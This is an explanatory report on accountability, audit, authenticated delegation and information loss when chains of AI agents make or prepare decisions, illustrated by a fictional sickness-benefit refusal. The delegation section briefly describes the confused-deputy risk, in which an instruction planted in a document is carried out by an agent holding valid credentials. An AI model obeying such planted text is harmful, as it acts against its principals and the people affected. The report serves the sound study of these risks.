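# Delegating decisions and control of information to AI systems that work with one another: accountability, audit and human responsibility

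## What is handed over when AI systems decide together

An AI *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools or act on other systems. For example, a system that looks up a customer's account, drafts a reply, sends it and files a note is an agent, but a chatbot that answers a single question is not. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text, including commands that operate other software.

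Organisations have begun to connect agents to one another. A *chain* is two or more agents whose outputs feed one another before a decision or action results. It may branch, and parts of the work may run in parallel. Many chains have a *coordinating agent* (engineers usually say "orchestrator"), which splits the task and assigns the parts to other agents. A *handoff* is the point at which one agent passes a task, information or authority to another. The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its *principal*. When an outside company is involved, it also matters who is the *provider*, which builds or supplies an AI system, and who is the *deployer*, which uses it in its own operations.

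*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reserves the word "delegation" for cases where authority and responsibility move with the work, so that accountability for the outcome is at stake. Splitting up a task is not enough. A program that calls a subroutine to sort a list hands over little more than labour, while an agent that asks another agent to judge a medical report also hands over some authority and responsibility for that judgement.

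### The example claim

In this entirely fictional example, five AI agents and one official process claims at a public office that pays sickness benefit.

| Party | Task | Works from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, the coordinating agent | Splits the claim into parts, assigns them, proposes a decision | The claim form and whatever the other agents return |
| Agent B | Summarises the file | The whole file, with the doctor's letter |
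| Agent C, which an outside company runs | Assesses the medical evidence | B's summary |
| Agent D | Checks A's proposal | The proposal, B's summary, C's assessment |
| Agent E | Writes the letter to the claimant | The proposal after D's check |
| The official | Approves or rejects | The proposal, the result of D's check, the draft letter |

The office is the deployer of the chain and the principal of its agents. The outside company is the provider of C. The claimant has the most to lose but is not a principal of any agent in the chain.

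The claimant's doctor wrote that the claimant "probably" cannot work more than ten hours a week, and recommended a reassessment in March. B summarises this as "can work ten hours". C assesses the claimant on that basis, and A proposes a refusal. D finds the proposal consistent with the summary, E drafts the letter, and the official approves the refusal.

The summary comes close to reversing the doctor's sentence. The doctor's statement was that the claimant can probably manage at most 10 hours a week, but the summary amounts to saying that the claimant can manage at least 10. A claimant who cannot work at all would fit the doctor's statement but contradict the summary. The summary also omits the doctor's doubt and the date, so a finding that the doctor wanted someone to revisit in March now reads as permanent.

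No agent after B does anything odd, because "can work ten hours" is an ordinary thing to find in a summary. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from the study of human organisations, the *zone of indifference*, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without stopping to think about them. They argue that a wide zone lets small mismatches travel down a long chain, because no single request looks wrong enough to challenge.

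### The decision, and the information under it

In an arrangement like this one, an AI system can be given the decision (here, whether to pay), *information control*, or both. Information control means deciding what to retrieve, leave out, summarise, rank, pass on or show to the next decider. The benefit office kept the decision with an official and gave most of the information control to B.

The official can still say no, and in that sense a human decides. But the power to say no is useful only if the official can tell when to use it, and in this case the warning sign was the word "probably" in the doctor's letter. A careful official who saw that letter would at least have asked a question. An official who sees only the proposal, a check that found no problems and a draft letter has nothing to ask about. The official still makes the decision in name, but B has already chosen the information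 it is based on.

Offices have always worked like this, and the distinction does not depend on AI. Ministers sign on the strength of a short brief, and senior caseworkers rely on a junior's note. In the example claim, however, no employee of the office reads the doctor's letter between its arrival and the refusal. In the older arrangement, somebody had read it, and the senior could ask that person what the doctor had written. Asking B is a poorer substitute because, as an opinion article in Observer (2026) points out, a model asked why it produced an answer generates a plausible explanation after the fact, which may misrepresent what drove the answer.

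Another reply is that the official could always open the file. If officials routinely do so, the office has kept control of information and only gained a summary. Whether a person has lost that control therefore depends less on permission than on practice, meaning how many minutes each case gets, what the screen shows first and how often anyone opens the file. An organisation chart with a human at the end of the chain doesn't show these practices.

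### How far organisations already work this way

The best recent figures come from finance, where firms report that humans still make the decisions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, received full responses from 105 firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of them had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans made and executed, and that only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. The results describe only the firms that took part.

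These numbers, though, describe only who makes the decision, and a firm could lose almost any amount of control over information without changing them. An agent that recommends has already chosen what to put forward, so a firm can truthfully report that its staff decide even if they see only what the agent selected. Businesses also want AI largely for finding and condensing material. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports from a US Census Bureau survey that, after writing and editing, the most common uses of generative AI in workers' tasks were searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). These figures cover all generative AI, not only agents.

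EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a press release on a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, reports that 83% of organisations use agents for lower-risk internal tasks such as searching and summarising, and 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. The second figure is far higher than the Bank of England's 2%, but the respondents differ and so do the questions, since an agent can approve one kind of material decision without having broad autonomy. EY also earns money advising companies on these matters, so its figures deserve less weight than the regulators'.

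Limiting how long agents run before a person steps in may not remove the worry. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams that had put agents into service. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites its main result, that 68% of production agents execute at most ten steps before they need human intervention. The example claim reaches the official after about seven handoffs, so depending on how one counts steps, a chain of that length could fall within ten steps and pass for a tightly supervised system. The study is also from 2025, and practice may have changed since.

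It is harder to establish how many organisations run chains of agents rather than single agents. The UK's statistics office, ONS, puts AI use at about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees in June 2026, but its list of technologies, which runs from language models to robotics, has no category for agents. A British government telephone survey, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, found in early 2025 that 7% of businesses using AI had adopted agentic AI, but it excluded public administration, such as benefit offices. The software company Databricks claims that use of multi-agent systems rose 327% over four months. iStart's *AI agents are booming, deployments are not* describes the figures in the company's report as vague and usually just percentages. Without a starting level, a growth rate could describe a handful of systems or a great many.

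### Answering for the result

If the claimant objects, the office can point to the official's approval, but that shows only that someone clicked. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three notions that people tend to confuse in such cases.

*Accountability*, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system kept to the rules and can assign responsibility if it did not. A system has *auditability* when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for accountability. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility. Auditing happens after a complaint, but the system must be auditable beforehand, because an auditor cannot examine a handoff if the office kept no record of it. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions for auditability, which range from a usable record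 of each action to protection against tampering.

Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Their definitions make this nearly a truism, and it leaves much open. Without evidence, nobody can determine what went wrong in the example claim, but a tribunal could still order the office to pay, perhaps because the office cannot explain itself. Missing records therefore do not by themselves protect anyone from the consequences.

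For the benefit office, a *defensible decision* is one whose maker can show a reviewer the authority for it, the evidence and reasons behind it, and a sound process. A decision can pass an audit without meeting this standard. The rules that Nian and colleagues have in mind are ones a machine can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval from a user. Under the rule "an official approves every refusal", the example claim gets the verdict "comply" because its record contains the approval. The refusal is still indefensible, because the doctor never wrote that the claimant can work ten hours. An office may also refuse a claim rightly and be unable to show why.

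"Responsible" is also ambiguous. *Moral responsibility* is about whether it is fair to blame or credit a person, which usually depends on what they knew or should have known and what they could control. *Legal liability* is about whether the law requires a person or an organisation to provide compensation, make a correction or pay a penalty. It can fall on an organisation as a whole, and in some areas of law it does not require fault. The official in the example may deserve little blame while the office owes the claimant a full remedy. Philosophers disagree about whether a chain can also leave a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no person fairly bears responsibility.

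According to Legal 500, four UK regulators said in a joint statement in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The statement covers personal agents that shop and communicate for their users, so it does not apply directly to a benefit office, but the office would find it hard to argue for a looser standard.

The refusal letter leaves three questions, which are easy to confuse and which can have different answers.

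To reconstruct the result, someone would have to recover the doctor's letter, B's summary, what C received and returned, which items D compared, and what the official saw on screen. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records an agent's call to an outside service but omits that another agent had assigned the task. With only that log, an auditor can trace responsibility no further back than the agent that made the call.

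Even a complete reconstruction of the decision might not let the office justify a refusal to the claimant, because it might show only that the refusal rests on a mistake. The office owes the claimant reasons that bear on their own case, and the fact that the summary was consistent with the proposal is not a reason to think that a sick person can work.

**Who is accountable?** The Observer article imagines a medical chain in which agents help with a diagnosis, write the prescription, and check and dispense the drug, and the patient receives the wrong medication. Each company has at best a log of its own part, none has a record of what passed between them, and whoever the patient can see gets the blame. The article estimates that such a chain is a few years away, and recommends a named person for each deployed system, with the authority to change it or shut it down. As the article concedes,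 this settles accountability inside one company, but the medical chain involves five. The benefit office has the same problem on a smaller scale with agent C. Legal 500 reports that 81% of respondents to the Bank of England survey relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for their highly material third-party systems. If the benefit office does the same, it will know what happened inside C only through the outside company's assurances and a contract that the claimant did not sign.

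## How authority passes from a person to an agent and on to other agents

In the invented benefit claim, agent A belongs to the benefit office and agent C runs on an outside company's machines. When A asks C for a medical assessment, the company must check whether the request comes from A, whether A is acting for the office, and whether the office allows A to order assessments. Checking who is asking is called *authentication*, and deciding what the asker may do is called *authorisation*.

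Ordinary software has long been able to act on a person's behalf. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol for granting access, a traveller can let a calendar service read an itinerary that an airline holds. The calendar service receives a *token*, a piece of data that the airline's system accepts as proof of permission, even while the traveller is offline. This scheme suits agents badly. *AI Identity* (2026) describes two outcomes when developers use OAuth for agents without changing it. Either the agent reuses its user's token, so the service cannot tell the agent from the person, or it holds a permanent key that gives it far more access than the task needs.

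### One delegation, step by step

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a remedy that builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that deals with logging in. They call it *authenticated delegation*. An outsider must be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for what it is trying to do. At the fictional benefit office, with the head of claims as the responsible person, it might run like this:

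1. The head of claims logs in through an *identity provider*, a service that vouches for users, and instructs A to process sickness-benefit claims.
2. She registers A with the same provider. A now has an identity token of its own, which can hold a unique identifier and a description of A's abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a *delegation token*. It refers to her identity token and to A's, and it sets the limits: which files A may open, how much it may spend on assessments, and when the permission ends.
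4. A presents the token to C's company, whose software checks the signature, both identities and the limits before C starts work.
5. A tells C in ordinary language what C may do. C replies with a precise version, such as "read-only access to one summary", and either A or the head of claims approves it. The office keeps a copy.
6. If the head of claims loses confidence in A, she revokes the token. It can contain an address where other systems check whether it is still valid.

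Revocation only stops further use. If she withdraws B's permission on Thursday, the summary that C read on Wednesday is still in C's assessment.

The identity in step 2 also guarantees less than it seems to. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out that an operator can replace an agent's model while the agent's credentials stay valid. They propose tying the identity to a fingerprint of the model and to ongoing measurements of its behaviour. Without a safeguard like this, C's company could replace C's model and the office would still see the same credential.

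Setting the limits in step 3 is hard because people give instructions in ordinary language, while computers enforce rules about files and tools. South and colleagues separate *resource scoping* (which data and tools an agent may use) from *task scoping* (what it may do with them). They want conventional software to enforce the resource limits, since a language model can misread an instruction or follow a malicious one. In their proposal, a language model may translate the person's wishes into formal rules, which the person then reviews. South and colleagues concede that reviewers will miss subtle translation errors and that review gets harder as the rules grow longer.

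In the benefit office, B's mistake was in how it carried out its task. An access rule can keep B out of the staff records, but it can't make B keep the word "probably" in a summary. The office can instruct B to summarise faithfully, but B may not follow the instruction.

### Each agent gets part of what its appointer had

An agent should not be allowed to do anything that the agent appointing it may not do. If P(A) is the set of things that agent A may do, and A appoints agent B, the rule is P(B) ⊆ P(A). If B then appoints a further agent F, P(F) ⊆ P(B) ⊆ P(A), so authority cannot grow however long the chain becomes. Tomašev and colleagues also ask that the appointed agent get only the permissions its sub-task needs, down to particular database rows or operations, so that an intruder who takes over one agent at the edge does not gain control of the whole system.

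For the example claim, the permissions could look like this:

| Agent | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read the whole file, appoint B to E, propose a decision | Approve or refuse the claim, pay |
| B | Read the whole file, write a summary | Change the file, appoint other agents |
| C | Read B's summary, return an assessment | Open the file |
| D | Read the proposal, the summary and the assessment | Change the proposal |
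| E | Read the proposal, draft a letter | Send the letter |

The approval stays outside the table because it belongs to the official, and no agent can pass on a power that it never had.

In the table, A works only from the claim form and whatever the other agents return, but it needs permission to read the whole file so that it can give that permission to B. A coordinating agent therefore tends to collect every permission that any of its helpers will need, which makes it the most useful agent for an attacker to compromise. The office could avoid this by appointing B itself, or by letting A grant access that A cannot use, though the second arrangement gives up the subset rule in its simple form.

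C's row also poses a problem. It is cautious, since an outside company sees only one summary from a sick person's file, but it also means that C could not have opened the doctor's letter even if the summary had looked odd. South and colleagues give a medical example of a related problem. A text-only agent logs in to a patient portal, cannot process a specialist's video assessment, and recommends a diagnosis without it, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. They propose a credential that states the agent's limitations, so that the portal can call for a human to review the video. C's credential could likewise state that C has seen only a summary, and the office could require a person to read the letter in such cases.

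Treating authority as a set of permissions also works badly for budgets. If A may spend £500 on assessments and gives three agents the same limit, each agent obeys the subset rule, but together they can spend £1,500. Somebody has to keep a running total of their spending. Payment systems face this problem every day, and one of them has the most fully specified delegation credential of those discussed here.

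### Signed mandates for payments

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 so that agents could buy things for people. It uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the money and covers what the agent may pay. These replace the "intent" and "cart" mandates in older descriptions such as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

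Suppose a shopper asks an agent for running shoes and stays at the screen. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of its exact contents and price. The agent drafts the checkout mandate and the payment mandate and sends them to a *trusted surface*, a screen that must run on conventional software without a language model. The shopper sees the purchase there and confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. Each mandate contains a *hash* of the merchant's record, a short code computed from the record that changes if anyone alters it. The provider of the shopper's payment credentials checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against its own cart and starts the payment. Signed receipts go back along the same route.

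A shopper who wants to leave before the purchase approves *open* mandates, which set the conditions it must meet. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent, and the specification recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish. When the price drops, the agent signs *closed* mandates for the actual purchase with its own key and hands over both versions. The merchant and the payment companies then use conventional software to check that the purchase meets the conditions. An unsure merchant can refuse to proceed until the shopper returns to confirm.

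Such a check works only for conditions that someone has made exact. Another example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. A computer can compare a price with $1,000, but it can't check "close to the main stage" until someone defines which seats count. As for the running total, the specification forbids the shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the merchant or payment company rejected the previous one. This prevents several purchases on one permission, but the agent that must follow the rule is the one the mandate is meant to restrain.

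In a dispute, the parties can recompute the hashes, match the receipts to the mandates and use the result as evidence of what the user and each company saw. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't prove what the user wanted, because the shopping agent writes the mandate and the specification leaves open how the agent works out the shopper's wishes. If the shopper asked for shoes that can be returned, the agent forgot the condition, and the shopper confirmed without noticing, the mandate proves consent to the wrong purchase. The official in the example claim is in a similar position. In one variant, the agent's provider signs with its own key on the user's behalf, so the evidence depends on the provider being trustworthy.

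AP2 doesn't settle who bears the loss either. Its documentation raises the question of whether the user, the developer, the merchant or a payment company should be responsible for a wrong purchase, and offers evidence to help payment networks write their own rules.

The gap is plainer for chains of agents. According to AP2, one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but this is "outside the scope of the current specification". There is also little experience with the protocol, which the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, has taken over from Google. Lumar (2026), a software vendor that tracks such protocols, found early pilots in July but no production use by a third party that it could verify.

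### The protocols that connect agents, and the standards effort

AP2 is an extension of A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that agents use to find and message one another. MCP (Model Context Protocol), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects a model to outside tools and data. In the example claim, A could send C its request through A2A, and B could open the file through MCP. According to IETF's *AAP* (2026), a draft that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, both protocols convey messages and tool calls but do not themselves define authorisation with verified limits. The draft promotes its own protocol to fill that gap, so it may overstate the gap. However, South and colleagues made a similar complaint about MCP in January 2025, a few months after its introduction.

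The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support work in international standards bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. NIST took comments on a paper about agent identity until 2 April and planned to hold listening sessions from that month. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the identity project may lead to a demonstration of how existing access standards apply to agents. It adds that NIST's work is not binding, but that supervisors and public buyers often base their expectations on it.

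### The liability firebreak

An agent can keep within its permissions and still pass on a bad instruction. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat this as one of the main problems in their February 2026 design for delegation in future systems. Today's models carry out any request that their safety training and system instructions don't rule out, and these requests make up the model's "zone of indifference". Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when an acceptable request is ambiguous in its context, and then challenge it or ask a person. In the example claim, C would have had to ask whether "can work ten hours" meant at least ten or at most ten.

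Under one proposal, liability would follow the contracts. If A hires B and B hires C, then A holds B liable for C's failures, and B recovers the loss from C. B checks C's work and sends A signed confirmation, so A relies on B's ability to monitor C rather than monitoring C directly. Because no user can be expected to inspect the far end of a long chain, the proposal includes *liability firebreaks*, points fixed by contract at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

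As Ramil and colleagues note, an agent is not a legal person, so the agent itself cannot be held liable. It also has no money of its own. Saying that an agent accepts liability therefore makes sense only as shorthand for a promise by some company, and the value of that promise depends on the company. The company will want to cap the sum and control when its agent may commit it, so accepting liability is one more permission that somebody has to limit.

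A deposit could put some money behind the promise. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the appointed agent put money into escrow before it starts, and lose it if a challenge succeeds. Ramil and colleagues similarly assign each agent collateral, a time limit and an accountable human. A deposit covers losses only up to its own size and, under Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, only within an agreed period for disputes. An error that surfaces after that period lowers the agent's reputation score, which does nothing for a claimant who discovers after eight months why the benefit never came. The claimant was also not a party to the escrow agreement.

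In the example claim, accepting liability would achieve very little. The office runs A, B, D and E, so if A accepted liability for them, the office would be both insurer and insured. C's company could accept liability for C and any agent that C hires, but the error came from B, and the company would reply that it had assessed what the office sent.

Stopping for human approval is more promising because it requires no money, though it does require someone's attention. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permissions without proper review because requests come too often. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore reserve interruptions for critical or uncertain cases. But the agent would then have to recognise the uncertainty, which B had already removed from the summary. A fixed stop, such as one before any medical evidence goes to an outside company, would not depend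 on an agent's judgement. The official would still need to see the doctor's letter alongside the summary, or the stop would only add another approval of "can work ten hours".

### Where the mechanism breaks

Suppose the office lets A find its own helpers. The head of claims signs A's token in the morning, and in the afternoon A receives a letter in Portuguese and picks a translation agent from a marketplace. She cannot have approved that particular agent. At most, she approved A's power to appoint others. Tomašev and colleagues recommend separate permissions for this, since an agent may be good at its own task but a poor judge of other agents. They also recommend that an outside verifier approve doubtful appointments. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes a standard way to represent and validate such a chain of delegations. It could establish that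 A appointed the translator under a valid grant, but not that the translator was competent. If A also approved the translator's interpretation of its own limits, as South and colleagues' scheme allows, no human reviewed the appointment at all.

Delegation is harder to control when a chain crosses company borders. *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that lets every system in a chain of three agents trace the authority back to the person who first gave it. C's company may hire a further agent and prefer not to reveal its supplier to the office. The office's limits then hold only if systems it does not run enforce them, and a revocation has to reach companies it may never have heard of. The *AAP* draft proposes mutual trust between the bodies that issue credentials, and a maximum time for a revocation to spread. A separate draft with the same initials, IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0*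 (2026), would record delegation chains inside OAuth tokens. Such drafts are work in progress and lapse after six months, which for this one means August 2026 unless a new version replaced it.

Broad permissions are a risk even when all the agents belong to one organisation. The subset rule lets an agent pass on all of its own permissions, so if the office gives A access to every claimant's file because that is quicker to set up than access per claim, A can give the same access to B, C, D and E. The danger is what security engineers call the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone plants an instruction in a document and an agent with valid credentials carries it out. Wider credentials let the planted instruction do more, and they will still pass every check because they are valid.

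Even if the office had avoided all these failures by naming every agent in advance, keeping each permission narrow and revoking nothing, the claimant in the example would have received the same refusal letter. A credential shows who was allowed to act. B's token would prove that it was allowed to read and summarise the doctor's letter, but to find out what happened to the word "probably", an investigator needs a log of what B received and what it wrote.

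## What happens to information when one AI passes it to another

An agent that passes on the content of a document usually writes a new text, and the next agent works from that. In the example claim, C never receives the doctor's letter, only what B wrote about it. Researchers have studied the effects of such rewriting with a version of the children's game of telephone. One model receives a text and writes its own version, a fresh copy of the model receives only that version and rewrites it, and so on.

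### A hundred handoffs

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran this game for 100 handoffs. Each agent was a new session of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with no memory of earlier steps, and each got the same instruction to share "the important parts" of the information with the next AI agent. After the last handoff, the researchers used a slightly different instruction to get a version for a human reader. They repeated the chain 100 times for each text.

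The first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 facts in it, including names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges. On average, 8.8 of them (34%) remained at the end. About two-thirds disappeared within the first 20 handoffs, and the count hardly changed after that. The text shrank to about 50 words but stayed on topic, because the model mostly deleted facts and seldom replaced them.

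The version for human readers restored almost none of the lost facts, containing 8.8 compared with 8.7 in the version just before it. The agent that wrote it could hardly have recovered more, since it had only those 50 words to work from.

| Type of fact | Still present after 100 handoffs | Handoffs until half were gone |
|---|---|---|
| Place names | 100% | More than 100 |
| Organisations, sums of money, quantities | 50% or more | More than 100 |
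| Dates, vote counts, names of people | 25–50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, durations, quotations | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Claims and hedges | Under 25% | 1 |

The last row matters most for the doctor's "probably", because half of the hedges were gone after a single handoff. But the article contained only two hedges (one was a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase"), so this figure comes from many runs on very little text. The averages also hide differences within a row. Quantities generally survived, yet only 2% of the people who later read the relayed article could say how many new jobs the plan included, which was 35.

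In a second test, which dealt with certainty alone, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same content but a tone that ranged from very hesitant to absurdly sure. On a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 10 (absolute certainty), the texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 handoffs, the hesitant texts had become surer and the sure ones more hesitant, and all ten scored close to 4.4.

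In the long run, AI relays make claims sound about equally certain rather than simply exaggerating them, so a reader of the final text can no longer tell a guess from a well-supported finding. For a benefit office, this is arguably as bad as exaggeration, because the office has to treat "probably" and "certainly" differently.

Disagreement was lost in a similar way. A text on data privacy attributed three views to the people who hold them. After 100 handoffs, fewer than one of the three views remained on average, and only 59% of the texts still acknowledged that the choice involves trade-offs. The model tended to replace "some people argue" with a neat framework of numbered parts. It rarely took a side, and mostly just left out the fact that people disagreed.

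Only emotion changed a great deal in the final version for humans. In posts about a change of job, anxiety was still the main emotion in 96% of the texts after 100 handoffs. When the model then wrote for a human reader, the share fell to 27%, and most of the anxious posts became hopeful. Anger fell from 94% to 59%. Another language model classified the emotions, so the exact numbers may be off, but the drop is very large. If a claimant writes to the office in distress, the last agent may remove that distress before the official reads the message, even if every earlier agent passed the distress on.

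### What readers made of the relayed text

For each kind of text, Ghafouri and Ferrara had about 200 people read either the original or the version at the end of the chain. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. In the sweetener experiment, readers rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale for the hesitant text and 0.90 for the assertive one. They also thought the relayed texts expressed a more appropriate degree of confidence.

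People seem to trust relayed text more and learn less from it, but these findings come from different experiments with different texts, so together they may be less alarming than they look. Readers of the relayed library article noticed that something was missing and rated it less sufficient than readers of the original did. Readers of the relayed privacy text found it less fair to the different views. Ghafouri and Ferrara had written the sweetener originals to sound unusually timid or unusually sure, and smoothing out that tone may have been enough to make them more believable. For the official in the example claim, the results support a narrower conclusion, that readers may well prefer a relayed text when the relay removes only an odd degree of certainty.

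### How much depends on the instruction

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies that use language models to simulate people, also tested how the wording of instructions affects the telephone game. It re-ran an earlier game with 15 agents, whose instructions told them to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the meaning drifted from the original significantly faster. The drift did not differ significantly from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, but a comparison this small could easily miss a real difference.

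The audit was meant to test whether such simulations tell us anything about human societies, and it re-ran a different game from Ghafouri and Ferrara's, but its lesson still applies here. Telling a model to share the important parts encourages it to leave things out, so the 34% measures what one model does when told to select.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, found the same sensitivity in a different task. They had models translate English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined because his load fell off and wrote off a passing car. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the story had a bus being fined $50,000, and after 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock. A translating model has to produce something for every sentence, so its mistakes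 replace the facts, whereas the model in the library experiment mostly deleted them.

French did far less damage than Thai. A stricter prompt reduced the loss, and so did a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Ghafouri and Ferrara used a temperature of 1. Mohamed and colleagues used small models of seven to nine billion parameters, which are weak by current standards, so the lorry story is weak evidence of what a leading model would do today.

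Real chains are also much shorter. The doctor's sentence is rewritten perhaps four times before it reaches the official: in B's summary, C's assessment, A's proposal and E's letter. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested chains of about this length. Each brief contained twelve facts about, for instance, a software migration, and six agents in a row had to pass it on in full. A strong model still conveyed at least 97.3% of the facts after the sixth handoff, whatever the message format. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters ended 18 to 37 percentage points lower.

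This probably means that short chains of strong models are reliable for plain copying. But Zeng tested only names, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions, none of them hedged with a word like "probably". Few agents in a working chain only copy, and B, C, A and E all transform the content they pass on. Zeng attributes the collapses in other experiments to weak models, or to chains whose stages have to transform the content.

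*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with only three agents. One interpreted a product report, another wrote an advertisement from it, and the third polished the advertisement. Each pursued its own role's goal and was not told to stay close to the source. For every product, the finished advertisement drifted from the report. Advertising is an extreme case because advertisements are supposed to leave out doubts.

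In a chain of three to six steps, the first few handoffs matter far more than the end state after 100. The evidence on those early handoffs is mixed. Strong models told to preserve everything lost almost nothing, while a model told to select dropped hedges immediately. B has to select, because its job is to summarise. Ghafouri and Ferrara expect their pattern to hold for other models, but they tested only one family, and their curve can't be used to estimate an error rate for the benefit office.

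### How "probably" and "March" disappear

B's summary of the doctor's letter left out "probably", which is unsurprising given the telephone experiments. It also left out "March", the doctor's date for a reassessment. That is less typical, since dates in the library article lasted for at least several handoffs. If the office asked B to summarise what the claimant can do, B may have dropped the date because it didn't answer that question. The summary also turned a maximum into something like a minimum. This changes the meaning rather than just omitting a detail, so it is closer to the lorry driver example than to the library article.

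From here on, the agents could all be excellent and it would not help. Many different letters lead to the summary "can work ten hours", including one in which the doctor is certain, one in which ten hours is the least the claimant can manage, and one that mentions no reassessment. Anybody who has only the summary cannot tell which of these letters arrived. Information theory has a general statement of this, the *data-processing inequality*. If X is the letter, Y the summary, and Z an assessment that C bases on Y alone, then

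I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I(X; Y) measures how much Y reveals about X. No processing of the summary can make the assessment more informative about the letter than the summary was. C could guess that doctors usually hedge, but that is knowledge about doctors in general and would apply to every claimant.

The official therefore can't recover the doubt, the ceiling or the date. Because the summary reads fluently, the official also has no sign that anything is missing, whereas someone who sees a blacked-out line in a document knows where to ask.

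The official could also have learned the truth from the claim form, which A has and where the claimant may well have written that work is impossible. If the proposal had put that answer next to C's assessment, the official would have seen the conflict. But a coordinating agent that has to produce a single proposal will tend to resolve the conflict first, most likely in favour of the medical assessment, so the official sees only the resolution.

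### Choosing what the next agent sees

Rewriting is only one form of information control, and perhaps the easiest to notice, because a reader can compare the summary with the letter.

Information can also be lost earlier, during *retrieval*. Suppose the claimant's file runs to 300 pages and B uses a search tool to find the relevant ones. A search for "capacity for work" may miss a letter that mentions only hours per week. B's summary could then be faithful to everything B read and still omit the main piece of evidence. Somebody who compared the summary with the pages B read would find nothing wrong.

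Retrieval can also bring in material that should have been excluded. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents in a chain saw a small, coordinated set of real comments from the social network Threads before they formed a judgement. The strength of the comments' influence varied fourfold depending on which model saw them, but the arrangement of the chain made no difference. The agents almost never repeated the comments in their messages, so an auditor who read only those messages would miss the influence. To detect it, the auditor would have to know what each agent had been shown.

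*Ranking* determines what comes first and, when length or time is limited, what gets left out. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed how political arguments crowd each other out by relaying four arguments about new housing, first separately and then together in one text. After 100 handoffs, the argument from carbon emissions kept 34% of its key terms on its own, but only 14% in the shared text. Across this issue and another about a controversial campus speaker, the arguments that people tend to find persuasive kept 25% of their key terms in shared texts, while the less persuasive ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against a proposal survived about equally well. Ghafouri and Ferrara call this a filter for quality, which seems too generous, because the emissions argument was valid and only less likely to come to mind. Much the same is true of an unusual medical condition in a thick file.

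In *routing*, an agent chooses who handles a case. If B's summary mentions a claimant's back pain but leaves out their depression, A may send the claim to an assessor for back problems. That assessor will evaluate the back competently, and the record will look orderly, without showing that nobody asked about depression.

The last form is the *escalation rule*, which determines which cases reach a person. In the example, every case does. Suppose the office gets busy and has the official review only refusals where the medical evidence is uncertain, while the rest go out automatically. The measure of uncertainty would naturally come from C's assessment. C worked from "can work ten hours", which contains no uncertainty, so the refusal goes straight to the claimant. The rule fails on the cases it was meant to catch. The official is also unlikely to notice, because they see only claims whose summaries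 kept the doubts, and may conclude that the agents are good at noticing doubt.

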